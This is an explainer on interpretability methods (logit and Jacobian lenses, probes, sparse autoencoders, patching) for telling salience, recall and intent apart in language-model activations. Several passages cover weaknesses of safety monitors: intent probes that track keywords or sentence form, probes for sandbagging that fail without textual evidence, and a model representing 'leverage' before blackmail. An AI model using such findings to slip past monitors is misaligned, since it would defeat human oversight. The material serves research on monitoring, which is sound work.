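# Telling salience, recall and goal-directed representation apart in neural network activations

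## The question, and the tools for reading activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate vectors of numbers, called activations. Interpretability research aims to work out what these activations represent. Given only a language model's activations, researchers can often tell that the model is processing something to do with accountants, Spain or fraud. It is much harder to tell why the concept is there. The concept may come from the input, the network may have retrieved it from memory, or the network may be steering its output towards it.

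A story might mention that the narrator's neighbour is an accountant and then move on to the neighbour's dog. While the model processes the sentence about the dog, the concept *accountant* may still be active because the text has just mentioned it. This is called salience. A concept is salient when the input mentions or evokes it, whether or not the model uses it. Another passage might describe somebody who keeps a firm's books and files its tax returns, without naming the job. *Accountant* can also become active here, but the model has to supply the word. This is called recall, and it includes retrieval from the network's weights and from earlier in the context.

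Finally, suppose the model is describing a character's job and has written "She works as". The next word must be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant", or "a" if it is going to write "lawyer". An activation that stands for the coming noun and makes the article fit it is a goal-directed representation, meaning an internal state that stands for an outcome and shapes earlier steps to bring that outcome about. Such a representation is called intent when the outcome is something the system itself is going to do.

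A detector that outputs only "*accountant* is active" gives the same result for the dog, the bookkeeper and the article. The cases can also overlap, since a model that retrieves "accountant" from the bookkeeper's description may well go on to write it.

This distinction matters far more when the concept is blackmail or deceit than when it is a profession. A model should have *blackmail* active somewhere when it competently processes a crime novel or helps a lawyer with an extortion case. A monitor that treats every such activation as a plan will raise constant false alarms, while one that attributes them all to reading comprehension will miss a model that is about to send a threat. This is a practical problem. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found words such as "leverage" in the activations of Anthropic's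 Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it was still processing emails that gave it material for blackmail.

### Tokens, layers and directions

Most of the evidence comes from language models with the transformer architecture. Such a model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, usually several thousand numbers long. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Neither module overwrites the vector; each adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, accordingly write the state after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

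$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, and the other terms are what the modules have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, which is why most of the tools below operate on it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

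If *accountant* is active, something in this vector has to reflect it. Individual neurons, each a single number in the vector, often respond to several unrelated concepts, so looking for a direction works better than looking for an "accountant neuron". According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in the space of activations, and the projection $\phi^\top h$ approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. The vector $h$ is then a weighted sum of many such directions. The superposition hypothesis adds that models use more of these directions than the space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so the projection onto the *accountant* direction may also include a little of *auditor*.

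Barez and colleagues regard the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts have a curved or multi-dimensional geometry that no single direction captures. Failing to find *accountant* along one direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Probes, features and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. To build one for *accountant*, the researcher collects activations from passages that involve accountants and from passages that do not, then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w^\top h + b$ is high for the former and low for the latter. Probes take little compute to train and can target any property that someone can label, but they are limited by those labels. If every positive example was a passage that mentions an accountant, the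 probe has learned to detect whatever goes along with mentions, and its training included no examples labelled for words the model plans to write. Even a well-built probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the activation, not that the model uses it.

A feature is a direction that tends to fire on one concept and that usually comes out of a sparse dictionary method, without labels. The standard method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses an activation $h$ as a list $z$ of feature strengths and then rebuilds $h$ from the list. Training minimises

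$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, so that each activation must be explained by a few features from a very large dictionary. A researcher or an automated pipeline then names each feature by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. The name "accountant feature" therefore summarises where the feature fires but does not describe how later layers use it, which is why Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature.

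The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final steps to it straight away:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Sorting the scores gives a lens readout, a ranked list of vocabulary words for that layer and position. In effect the researcher is asking which token the model would produce if all the remaining layers added nothing. This works well near the output. In earlier layers it often yields gibberish, because the layers change the coordinates in which the vector encodes things, and $W_U$ fits only the final ones.

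One fix is the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that, because of this training target, the tuned lens tends to skip the unspoken intermediate step in a prompt and list the answer instead.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 as a more principled correction. Start with the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and nudge it slightly. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer state at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and the matrix of proportions is the Jacobian, the derivative of the later state with respect to the earlier one. The J-lens is the average of these matrices:

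$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over source positions, over the same and all later target positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each from a corpus that resembles pretraining text. The result is a single matrix per layer, which the researcher computes once and can then apply to any activation:

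$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. (For Sonnet 4.5 the team in fact took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's state, because the last layer sometimes introduced noise.)

The explainer *J-Space* (2026), published on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, followed in later layers by words such as "legs" and "claws". "Spiders" would be an odd next word for this sentence, but it appears in the readout because the concept is an intermediate step toward the answer.

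Gurnee and colleagues tested this more systematically on six sets of prompts, each of which required a known intermediate concept that was neither in the input nor the next word of the output. The J-lens recovered more of these concepts than either of the other two methods on all six sets. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which the team considered a strength because they wanted to expose intermediate steps. However, its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the imminent output.

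Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one vocabulary token. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with non-negative weights. At any one position, the J-space part of an activation accounts for at most about a tenth of its variance.

### What the averaging keeps and what it discards

Averaging is the step that matters most for telling the three roles of *accountant* apart. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes an activation's general tendency to make the model produce some word with the particular way the model uses the concept in that prompt. Suppose a researcher nudges the residual stream along the *accountant* direction in a thousand unrelated texts. The nudge might raise the probability of "deduction" in a tax guide, "he" in the story about the neighbour, and "an" after "She works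 as". These effects vary with the text, so they largely cancel in the average. The average retains the effect that the texts share, which is that the word "accountant" becomes somewhat more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

The formula shows the same thing. When a researcher applies the lens to an activation from the neighbour story, only $h_\ell$ comes from the story. $J_\ell$ replaces the layers that would have processed $h_\ell$, including their attention to the rest of the text, with their average behaviour on other texts. The readout therefore lists the words that such an activation would generally dispose the model to produce. Gurnee and colleagues call this kind of content verbalizable. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes such content as information that the model does not output but could if asked. *Accountant* may meet that description in all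 three cases above.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, put numbers on what survives. For a direction $v$ of unit length, the size of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect that a nudge along $v$ has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is high if the effect stays much the same from one later token position to the next, as with a document's topic, and low if it keeps changing, as with part of speech. Context coherence, $\rho_c$, is high if the effect is the same in different texts. A direction can therefore have a large effect in every prompt and still almost vanish from the lens if that effect differs from prompt to prompt. This is a concern for anyone using the J-lens to find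 plans. If a model steers towards a word through directions whose effects depend heavily on the sentence, the lens will give those directions little weight, and the readout will show the word without showing what steers the model towards it.

Researchers still disagree about what the average is mathematically. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that it approximates the best linear prediction of the model's future final-layer states, and would match it exactly if activations were Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, and that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. Yan and colleagues do measure the error on the open model Qwen3-8B, and find that it grows with distance from the output, which would help explain the noise in early layers. More relevant here, they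 find that most of the influence that goes into the average runs from a token to itself and its near neighbours, or passes through a few special positions. So although the average covers effects "now or later", it mostly reflects those that come soon.

Gurnee and colleagues note two further limits. The lens can name only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears, if at all, as "prompt" and "injection". A readout also lists concepts without showing how they relate. At the sentence about the dog, it might list "neighbour", "dog" and "accountant" without indicating that the accountant is the neighbour, or that the model has no plan to write "accountant" again.

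Layer depth is of limited help in separating an upcoming word from a recently mentioned one. The final layers switch to the next token, so a concept at the top of the list there is probably about to appear in the output. But after "She works as" the next token is "an", so the final layers should list "an". *Accountant* would have to show up in the middle layers, where a recent mention could also put it.

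### Ablation, steering and patching

Reading tools do not change the model's computation. To find out whether the model uses what a probe or lens has found, researchers change the activation and let the remaining layers run. The J-lens needs this test too, even though its directions come from average causal effects. As *J-Space* points out, only an intervention can establish what a direction does in a particular prompt.

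Ablation removes a direction, feature or component from the computation. For a direction $v$, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\,v$$

If the output changes, the model was relying on something in that direction, but if it doesn't, the model may still have had the same information elsewhere.

Steering instead adds a direction, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A researcher who adds the *accountant* direction while the model processes a passage about gardening learns how that concept can affect the output. Steering alone cannot show that the concept was affecting the output before the researcher added it.

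Patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another run, or swaps one concept for another. Gurnee and colleagues do the latter with J-lens vectors. To exchange a source concept $s$ for a target concept $t$, they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute how much of each the activation contains, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two amounts:

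$$h \leftarrow h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. Everything in the activation at right angles to both vectors stays as it was. When the team swapped *spider* for *ant* in a prompt that asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6.

The same operation may distinguish the two cases of *accountant*. After "She works as", a researcher could swap *accountant* for *lawyer* and look at the next word. A change from "an" to "a" would be evidence that the upcoming noun had been influencing the choice of article. In the sentence about the neighbour's dog, the same swap should make little difference to the next word, even if the readout had ranked *accountant* just as high.

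## Salience, or being active because the input brought it up

Whether the input brought a concept up is a question about causes, which a single input can't settle, so the test for salience is a comparison. Let $a_c(x)$ be the strength of concept $c$ on input $x$, on whatever scale the probe, feature or lens uses, and let $x'$ be the same input without the part that brings $c$ up. The difference

$$s_c = a_c(x) - a_c(x')$$

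is the amount of activation that salience accounts for. A large $s_c$ does not rule out that the model also uses the concept. The concept is *merely* salient when $s_c$ stays large although the concept has no bearing on the output, as with *accountant* in the sentence about the neighbour's dog.

An input can bring up *accountant* by containing the word or related words such as "ledger" and "audit". The topic alone may be enough, as in a story about a small firm's tax troubles. An instruction can also name the concept, even if only to forbid it ("do not mention accountants"). Each of these sources needs its own control, since deleting the word leaves the topic in place. Activation caused by related words or the topic is also partly recall, because the model has to supply *accountant* itself.

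Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared several of these sources directly. They took 136 scene-setting prompts for 17 concepts, such as "Describe an arctic environment" for *white bear*, and ran each in five versions. One was the plain prompt. The other four each added an instruction: to include a white bear, not to mention a white bear, not to mention "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers. A linear probe for the concept then scored the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. With activations averaged over all token positions, the ban had its largest effect at layer 1, where the mean score was 0.16 for the plain prompt, 0.66 for the ban by description, 0.79 for the ban by name and 0.76 for the request. Banning the concept by name therefore made it about as easy to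 decode as requesting it did, and banning it by description had most of the same effect. The concept's name still appeared in none of the responses to either ban, compared with 48.3% of responses to the request.

Part of this is trivial, because an average over all positions includes the words of the instruction, and at layer 1 a probe can more or less read "white bear" off the prompt. At the last token alone, the effect of the ban was smaller (from 0.39 to 0.67 at its peak, in layer 3) and faded in deeper layers, whereas the request kept the concept high through the middle and late layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the request keeps the concept relevant to what the model is generating. That is plausible, but their "mention" condition asks the model to write the word, so it combines a mention with a goal. Separating the two would have required a prompt that mentions the word without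 giving the model any instruction about it.

### Copying one sentence while told to think of something else

Gurnee and colleagues included such a condition in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They had Claude models copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while instructed to hold something else in mind. In one case the instruction was to concentrate on citrus fruits, and they read the J-lens at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first over a range of layers, sometimes with "lemon" close behind, and "thoughts", "imagine" and "imagery" also appeared in intermediate layers. In the last few layers the readout switched to "edly", the next piece of the sentence.

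The team ran three families of tasks. In the first, the model had to think of an instance of a category while copying, as with the fruit. In the second, it had to evaluate an expression such as 3² − 2 while copying, and the readout moved from "arithmetic" through "nine" to "seven" from earlier to later layers. In the third, it had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage while reading. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout contained "forty" and near misses such as 39 and 41. For the first two families, a trial counted as positive if the target ranked first at any layer and any position. For the third, the score was the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true line width.

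With no instruction, the target concept almost never appeared in the readout. Under "think about X", it appeared on a substantial fraction of trials, and the rate tended to be higher in larger models. Under "ignore" instructions, such as "X is irrelevant to this task", the rate was much lower but still above zero, because the instruction itself had put the concept into the readout.

The near-zero baseline makes the "think" result look stronger than it is, because the baseline prompts do not name the target. An appendix on phrasing adds a comparison with prompts that mention the target but give no instruction about it. In the category and arithmetic tasks, a mention alone put the target at the top of the readout on most trials, and an explicit instruction to focus on it raised that rate only modestly. "Whatever you do, do not think about X" produced roughly the same rate as a mention alone.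 Only the "irrelevant" phrasings brought the rate well below that, and they did so on every model. Results for line width differed throughout. Wording also mattered a great deal. On Opus 4.5, precision ranged from 14% to 56% across phrasings of the focus instruction alone.

Most of what looked like instruction-following in those two tasks may therefore be priming. However, the scoring could make "focus" and "mention" look more alike than they are, because it counts a concept that tops the readout once the same as one that stays on top for the whole sentence. A measure of strength or duration might separate them better. The "ignore" condition is better evidence for modulation, because it names the concept just as the bare mention does but produces less of it.

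Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a J-lens readout can pick up a property that an instruction merely names and miss one that the text actually has. They put "Imagine that the following code is written in Python" before a piece of JavaScript, and ran similar tests for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 stimuli each. The instruction typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations. A probe for the property itself, with its J-space component removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline, whereas text that had the property moved it by three to six. In one case, a past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" remained far down the lens ranking.

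### Failed suppression

The team also told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied the same kind of sentence. They used 40 concepts (30 famous named entities and 10 common nouns) and compared a post-trained model with its base model, the version before it had learned to act as an assistant. Both models copied the sentence perfectly every time, and in both, the forbidden concept reached the top five of the readout in nearly every trial.

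When the instruction was "don't think", a word beginning with "fail" also reached the top five on 93% of trials in the post-trained model and 17% in the base model. "Damn" did so on 82% and 30% of trials, respectively. Neither appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept.

The team tentatively reads "damn" as the model noticing its own failure, which would be a trace of metacognition (a representation of the model's own thinking). But they caution that they have no evidence that these words result from the failure rather than from the suppression instruction more generally. Separating the two would take trials in which suppression succeeded, and there were almost none. Salience is a serious alternative explanation, since "don't think about X" is a well-known game that people lose, and the instruction may evoke "fail" the way "ledger" evokes *accountant*. The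 gap between the two models doesn't show which explanation is right, because post-training could strengthen that association too.

### "Think" and "don't think"

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison without the J-lens. Lindsey told Claude models to copy a sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey had already derived a concept vector for each word from the model's activations in another context, and measured the cosine similarity between that vector and the activations on the copied sentence. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Similarity to the vectors for other, unrelated words served as a baseline.

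Every model represented the word above baseline under "think", and more strongly than under "don't think", where most models were still above baseline. The gap between the two instructions typically opened in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above baseline at the final layer, which Lindsey describes as a "motor impulse" to say the word. In more recent models such as Opus 4.1, the representation had returned to baseline by the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on the next token.

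Incentives produced a gap very similar to the one from orders, as when "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" was compared with the same sentence promising a punishment. The gap was weaker or absent for sentences that named the word without directing the model, such as "There is no such thing as aquariums" and its positive version, or "I don't often think about aquariums" and "I often think about aquariums". A "no" or "don't" near the word is therefore not enough to produce the difference.

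The effect also appears in models other than Claude. A 2026 replication found a gap between "think" and "don't think" in all 14 open models it covered, which ranged from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the gap showed no clear trend with size. The fall to baseline by the final layer was clearest in the largest Qwen models. Any control the models have seems weak, because telling two of them to suppress the signal that a deception probe reads did not make the probe perform worse.

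Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, reran the J-lens version of the experiment on three open models. Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary transformer, while Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125 pass the data through the same layers several times. Their modulation scores were:

| Model | Focus | Control | Suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
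| Huginn-0125 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Focusing raised the score in all three models. Suppression lowered it below the control only in Ouro, and in Huginn the score was slightly higher than the control.

### Voluntary control or priming

Lindsey points out that a model controls its activations in a trivial sense, since its own weights determine them. The interesting claim is that a model can do something like what a person does when deliberately holding a thought. The best evidence for this is that directives and incentives change how strongly the concept is activated, while other sentences with the same words hardly do. Simple priming can't explain this difference, because it would activate the concept to the same degree whenever the word was mentioned.

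A slightly richer kind of priming can explain the difference between "think about aquariums" and "don't think about aquariums". Lindsey suggests that the network may compute how much attention a piece of text deserves and tag it accordingly, so that later attention heads pick up more from the first instruction than from the second. This mechanism would not need to represent the model's own state. The effect also appears in models with under a billion parameters, which makes a simple mechanism more likely.

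Ordinary text statistics may also explain some of the results. The J-lens measures what an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. In human writing, a topic usually drops out after someone calls it irrelevant, but tends to come up again if someone must not think about it. A model that had learned only this would show the pattern that Gurnee and colleagues found, in which the J-lens reading for a topic is lower when the prompt calls it irrelevant than when the prompt merely mentions it, and about the same when the prompt says not to think about it. Nobody has tested this explanation against the alternatives.

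A more informative experiment would ask the model to bring up a concept that the prompt does not name. The citrus example only partly does this, because "orange" was not in the instruction but "citrus" evokes it with or without any effort. Gurnee and colleagues ran another test with the same weakness, in which they put a question before a passage whose next word was an adjective. When the question asked the model to predict the next word, the J-lens never listed "adjective" on the passage. When it asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" and related tokens appeared at three positions. Neither question contained the word "adjective", but "part of speech" is closely associated with it.

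Wang and Reid named a category, asked their three models to bring an absent concept to mind, and compared the concept with matched foils. The effect was about zero in all three models, whether or not they were asked. Wang and Reid argue that the lens cannot detect content that is not influencing the next token, and so cannot distinguish a concept that is "not held" from one that is "held but idle". That explanation is probably too strong, because the lens showed "orange" while the next token was "edly", so it does detect some content that plays no part in the next token. The null result is weak evidence against voluntary control in these models, and we can infer little from it about larger ones.

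None of these experiments shows a goal-directed representation either. The concept is active because of an instruction in the prompt, and the model copies the sentence the same way whether or not the concept is active. If thinking about *aquariums* is itself the intended outcome, the goal-directed representation would have to be some earlier state, and nobody measured one.

### Intent probes as keyword counters

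The same confound affects monitors. Developers train probes to detect malicious intent using malicious and harmless requests, but these requests also differ in wording. The probes often score almost perfectly. *The Illusion of Intent*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested how much of this performance depends on wording by removing the most predictive words. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models.

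AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks examples. Pick a malicious request $x^+$ and a harmless one $x^-$ at random, and let $f$ be the probe's score. Leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(f(x^+) > f(x^-)\right)$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every malicious request scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. Ten requests of each type make a hundred pairs of one malicious and one harmless request, and at an AUROC of 0.10 the malicious request scores higher in only ten of them.

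An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that the probe still separates the classes, but in the wrong order. Reversing its sign would bring the AUROC above 0.90, whereas a loss of information would have left it at about 0.5. One possible explanation is that malicious requests without their alarming words look blander than harmless requests that still contain "attack" or "kill". The result shows that the probe's direction does not track intent, but a different probe might still find information about intent in the activations.

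The paper's other test uses contrast sets, in which malicious and harmless prompts share their vocabulary and differ only in intent. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on these sets. In a pilot, probes became substantially more robust when trained on such pairs, a method the paper calls Contrastive Intent Probing.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for malicious requests can respond to a request's form as well as its keywords. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data. A naive Bayes classifier, which just counts words and short word sequences, scored above 95% on most of the same datasets. The researchers then replaced the harmful content and kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". One probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% accuracy on the original malicious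 requests to 20.6% on the harmless rewrites, so it still labelled about four in five of them malicious. With the alarming words gone, the probe was responding to the form of the request. Accuracy returned to 96.0% when the researchers paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their form. Words also mattered, with false positive rates between 40% and 80% on harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

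Probes can also detect a behaviour from evidence in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, another ICML 2026 paper, looked at probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, cut AUROC by 8 to 38 points. For model organisms that never put the behaviour into words, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is close to chance, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluations.

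Salience can be abstract, so evidence that a probe detects more than keywords doesn't rule it out. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROC of up to 98.85% when probes from the original models were used on models that had learned character-level ciphers. A keyword counter would fail on enciphered text, so those probes must detect something more abstract than strings of letters. But once a model has deciphered a request about a pathogen, the concept *pathogen* is active regardless of who is asking or why. The same paper finds that probes of this kind often flag harmless professional text that contains sensitive biological terms.

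Unsupervised features have the same problem. Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026) selected features that fired more on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these features fired when the team inserted a few tokens associated with them into text that contained no reasoning. For the rest, the team found non-reasoning texts on which the features fired and paraphrases of genuine reasoning on which they stopped firing.

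### Controls for salience

The most useful control is a matched mention. It keeps the word, its position and the number of times it occurs, and changes only whether the concept has a job to do. For a supposed plan to write "accountant", the comparison would be a passage that mentions an accountant just as recently but continues with the dog. The quantity to report is then

$$a_c(\text{goal}) - a_c(\text{mention})$$

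rather than the difference from a text that never brings the concept up. "Include white bear in the description" does not qualify as a matched mention, because it gives the model a reason to write the word.

Negated instructions provide a stronger comparison because they name the concept as something to avoid. If a detector scores "do not blackmail him" as high as a plan to blackmail him, it is detecting the topic. The phrasing has to vary, because "X is irrelevant" and "do not think about X" had quite different effects in the experiments above. A ban on something unrelated is also needed to control for the effect of bans in general. The amount of intervening text may matter too, and *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) provides 5,000 negated prompts that vary the type and length of the distracting text.

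For probes, the easiest check is a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that sees only which words occur and how often. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe might still be detecting more than word counts, but results on that dataset can't show that it is. The next step is to use pairs with identical word counts, such as "the manager asked the accountant to hide the loss" and "the accountant asked the manager to hide the loss". No bag-of-words classifier can score above 0.5 on such pairs, so any probe performance above that must come from how the model combined the words.

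## Recall, or being active because it was retrieved

A model can recall information from its weights, which hold what it learned in training, or from its context, the earlier tokens of the same text. When the text describes a bookkeeper's work without naming the job, the model can supply "accountant" only because it learned that connection in training. But if a story opens by saying that Maria is an accountant and later asks what Maria does, the model can find the answer in the story, even though its weights hold nothing about Maria.

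Editing the earlier text helps to tell retrieval from the context apart from retrieval from the weights. If the story is changed to open by saying that Maria is a lawyer, a model that retrieves from the context should have *lawyer* active at the question. With many ordinary texts, the model could retrieve the fact from either source, as when an article has already mentioned Michael Jordan's basketball career. Experiments on retrieval from the weights therefore use prompts that do not contain the answer, and experiments on retrieval from the context use invented characters with arbitrary traits.

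### Completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of"

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses this prompt to explain retrieval from the weights. His explanation appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), for which Anthropic invited responses to the J-lens paper.

At the token "Jordan", the residual stream at first reflects little more than the token itself, which could refer to a country, a river or any number of people. Attention then brings in the information that the previous token was "Michael". The two pieces add up in the residual stream, and the sum works as a key for the MLPs in the layers that follow. An MLP's output is, leaving out constant terms, a sum over its neurons:

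$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i f(k_i^\top h)\,v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ compares the activation $h$ with its input vector $k_i$, and the function $f$ lets the result through only if the match is good enough. In an idealised case, one neuron responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but to neither alone, and its output vector $v_i$ adds *basketball* and *Chicago*. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses much the same picture and describes it as a simplification, since real models spread features over many neurons.

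All of this happens at "Jordan". Because these transformers pass information only forwards through the text, the activation there cannot depend on the later words "plays the sport of". At "of", an attention head copies the sport attribute from the activation at "Jordan".

This account comes from a series of papers published between 2022 and 2024. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises them. Meng and colleagues (2022) pointed to early MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues (2023) described three stages: the model enriches the subject with attributes, moves information about the relation to the final position, and extracts the right attribute there. Nanda and colleagues (2023) described the earlier step, in which the model combines the tokens of a multi-token name at the name's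 last token.

Hernandez and colleagues (2023) then found that for many relations an approximately linear map is enough to get from the subject to the answer:

$$o \approx W_r s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the activation at the subject's last token, $o$ is a representation of the answer, and $W_r$ and $b_r$ depend only on the relation $r$. For example, the map for "plays the instrument" takes "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". Since the same $s$ gives different answers under different maps, it must contain many attributes at once. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which the subject's vector holds an "answers stack" with one part for every relation, and a later step selects the part it needs. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the vector needs only $6R\log(N) + 1$ numbers, so its length grows slowly with the number of subjects. The construction proves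 that a transformer could work this way, but it doesn't show that trained models do.

So most of what a model retrieves at a name goes unused on that occasion. Completing the prompt about sport requires *basketball* but not *Chicago*, and a sentence about Jordan arriving late for dinner may require neither. Nobody in this literature seems to have counted the unused attributes, but a model that retrieves attributes before it has seen the question is almost bound to retrieve some it doesn't need. Nanda does note that retrieved attributes can be useful in a more diffuse way, since an article about Jordan is more likely to mention basketball stadiums later on.

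The J-lens is especially likely to display idle attributes because it averages over effects on later tokens. Nanda points out that "basketball" is an improbable next word after "Jordan" but a plausible one further on. If a monitor uses the J-lens, the name of a company known for an accounting scandal could put *fraud* into the readout of a text about the company's car park.

### What the newer experiments change

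Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) show in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* that words before a name affect the lookup at that name, although the 2023 account makes the lookup sound independent of the rest of the text. Words after the name don't affect it. They tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid, and then changed the year to 2020, where the answer is Juventus.

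They first stopped chosen positions from attending to the year, over a window of neighbouring layers, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer $c$:

$$\Delta p = p_{\text{blocked}}(c) - p_{\text{base}}(c)$$

Blocking the path from the year to the name in early to middle layers lowered the probability. Blocking the path from the year to the final position also lowered it, from the middle layers onwards. The model therefore uses the year twice, and it relies on both routes for most prompts.

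Niwa and colleagues then patched the activation at the last token of the name from one year's run into another's. Patching 2010 into 2020, for instance, should raise the score for Real Madrid and lower the score for Juventus. All four models showed this pattern, and the scores for other years' answers hardly changed. A generic "2010" direction, estimated from other subjects, recovered at most about a quarter of the effect. So the activation at "Ronaldo" already favours the club for the right year. What a model retrieves at a name may therefore be somewhat more closely related to what it will need than the 2023 account suggests, provided the relevant information comes before the name.

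Hochman and colleagues also revised the account of where the lookup takes place. For prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they searched for the smallest set of layers that the entity's representation has to pass through. They first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze that representation and still get the answer "German". They then replaced the activations in as many of the remaining layers as possible with those from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, and kept only the layers the model needed to output "German". In their illustration, the search keeps layers 4 and 8 and skips those in between.

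In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, these paths usually involved several layers with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative path that was deeper and longer than the one the model normally takes. So if a researcher removes *basketball* at one layer and the model still answers "basketball", the model may have retrieved the fact again by another path.

The same spread over layers appears in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports how much of the correct prediction came back when parts of the computation were restored. No single MLP layer contributed more than about 0.03. Restoring MLPs 1 to 8 together gave 0.781, and adding the attention module of layer 0 raised this to 0.943, which fits a lookup that depends on what attention has already written at the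 subject's tokens.

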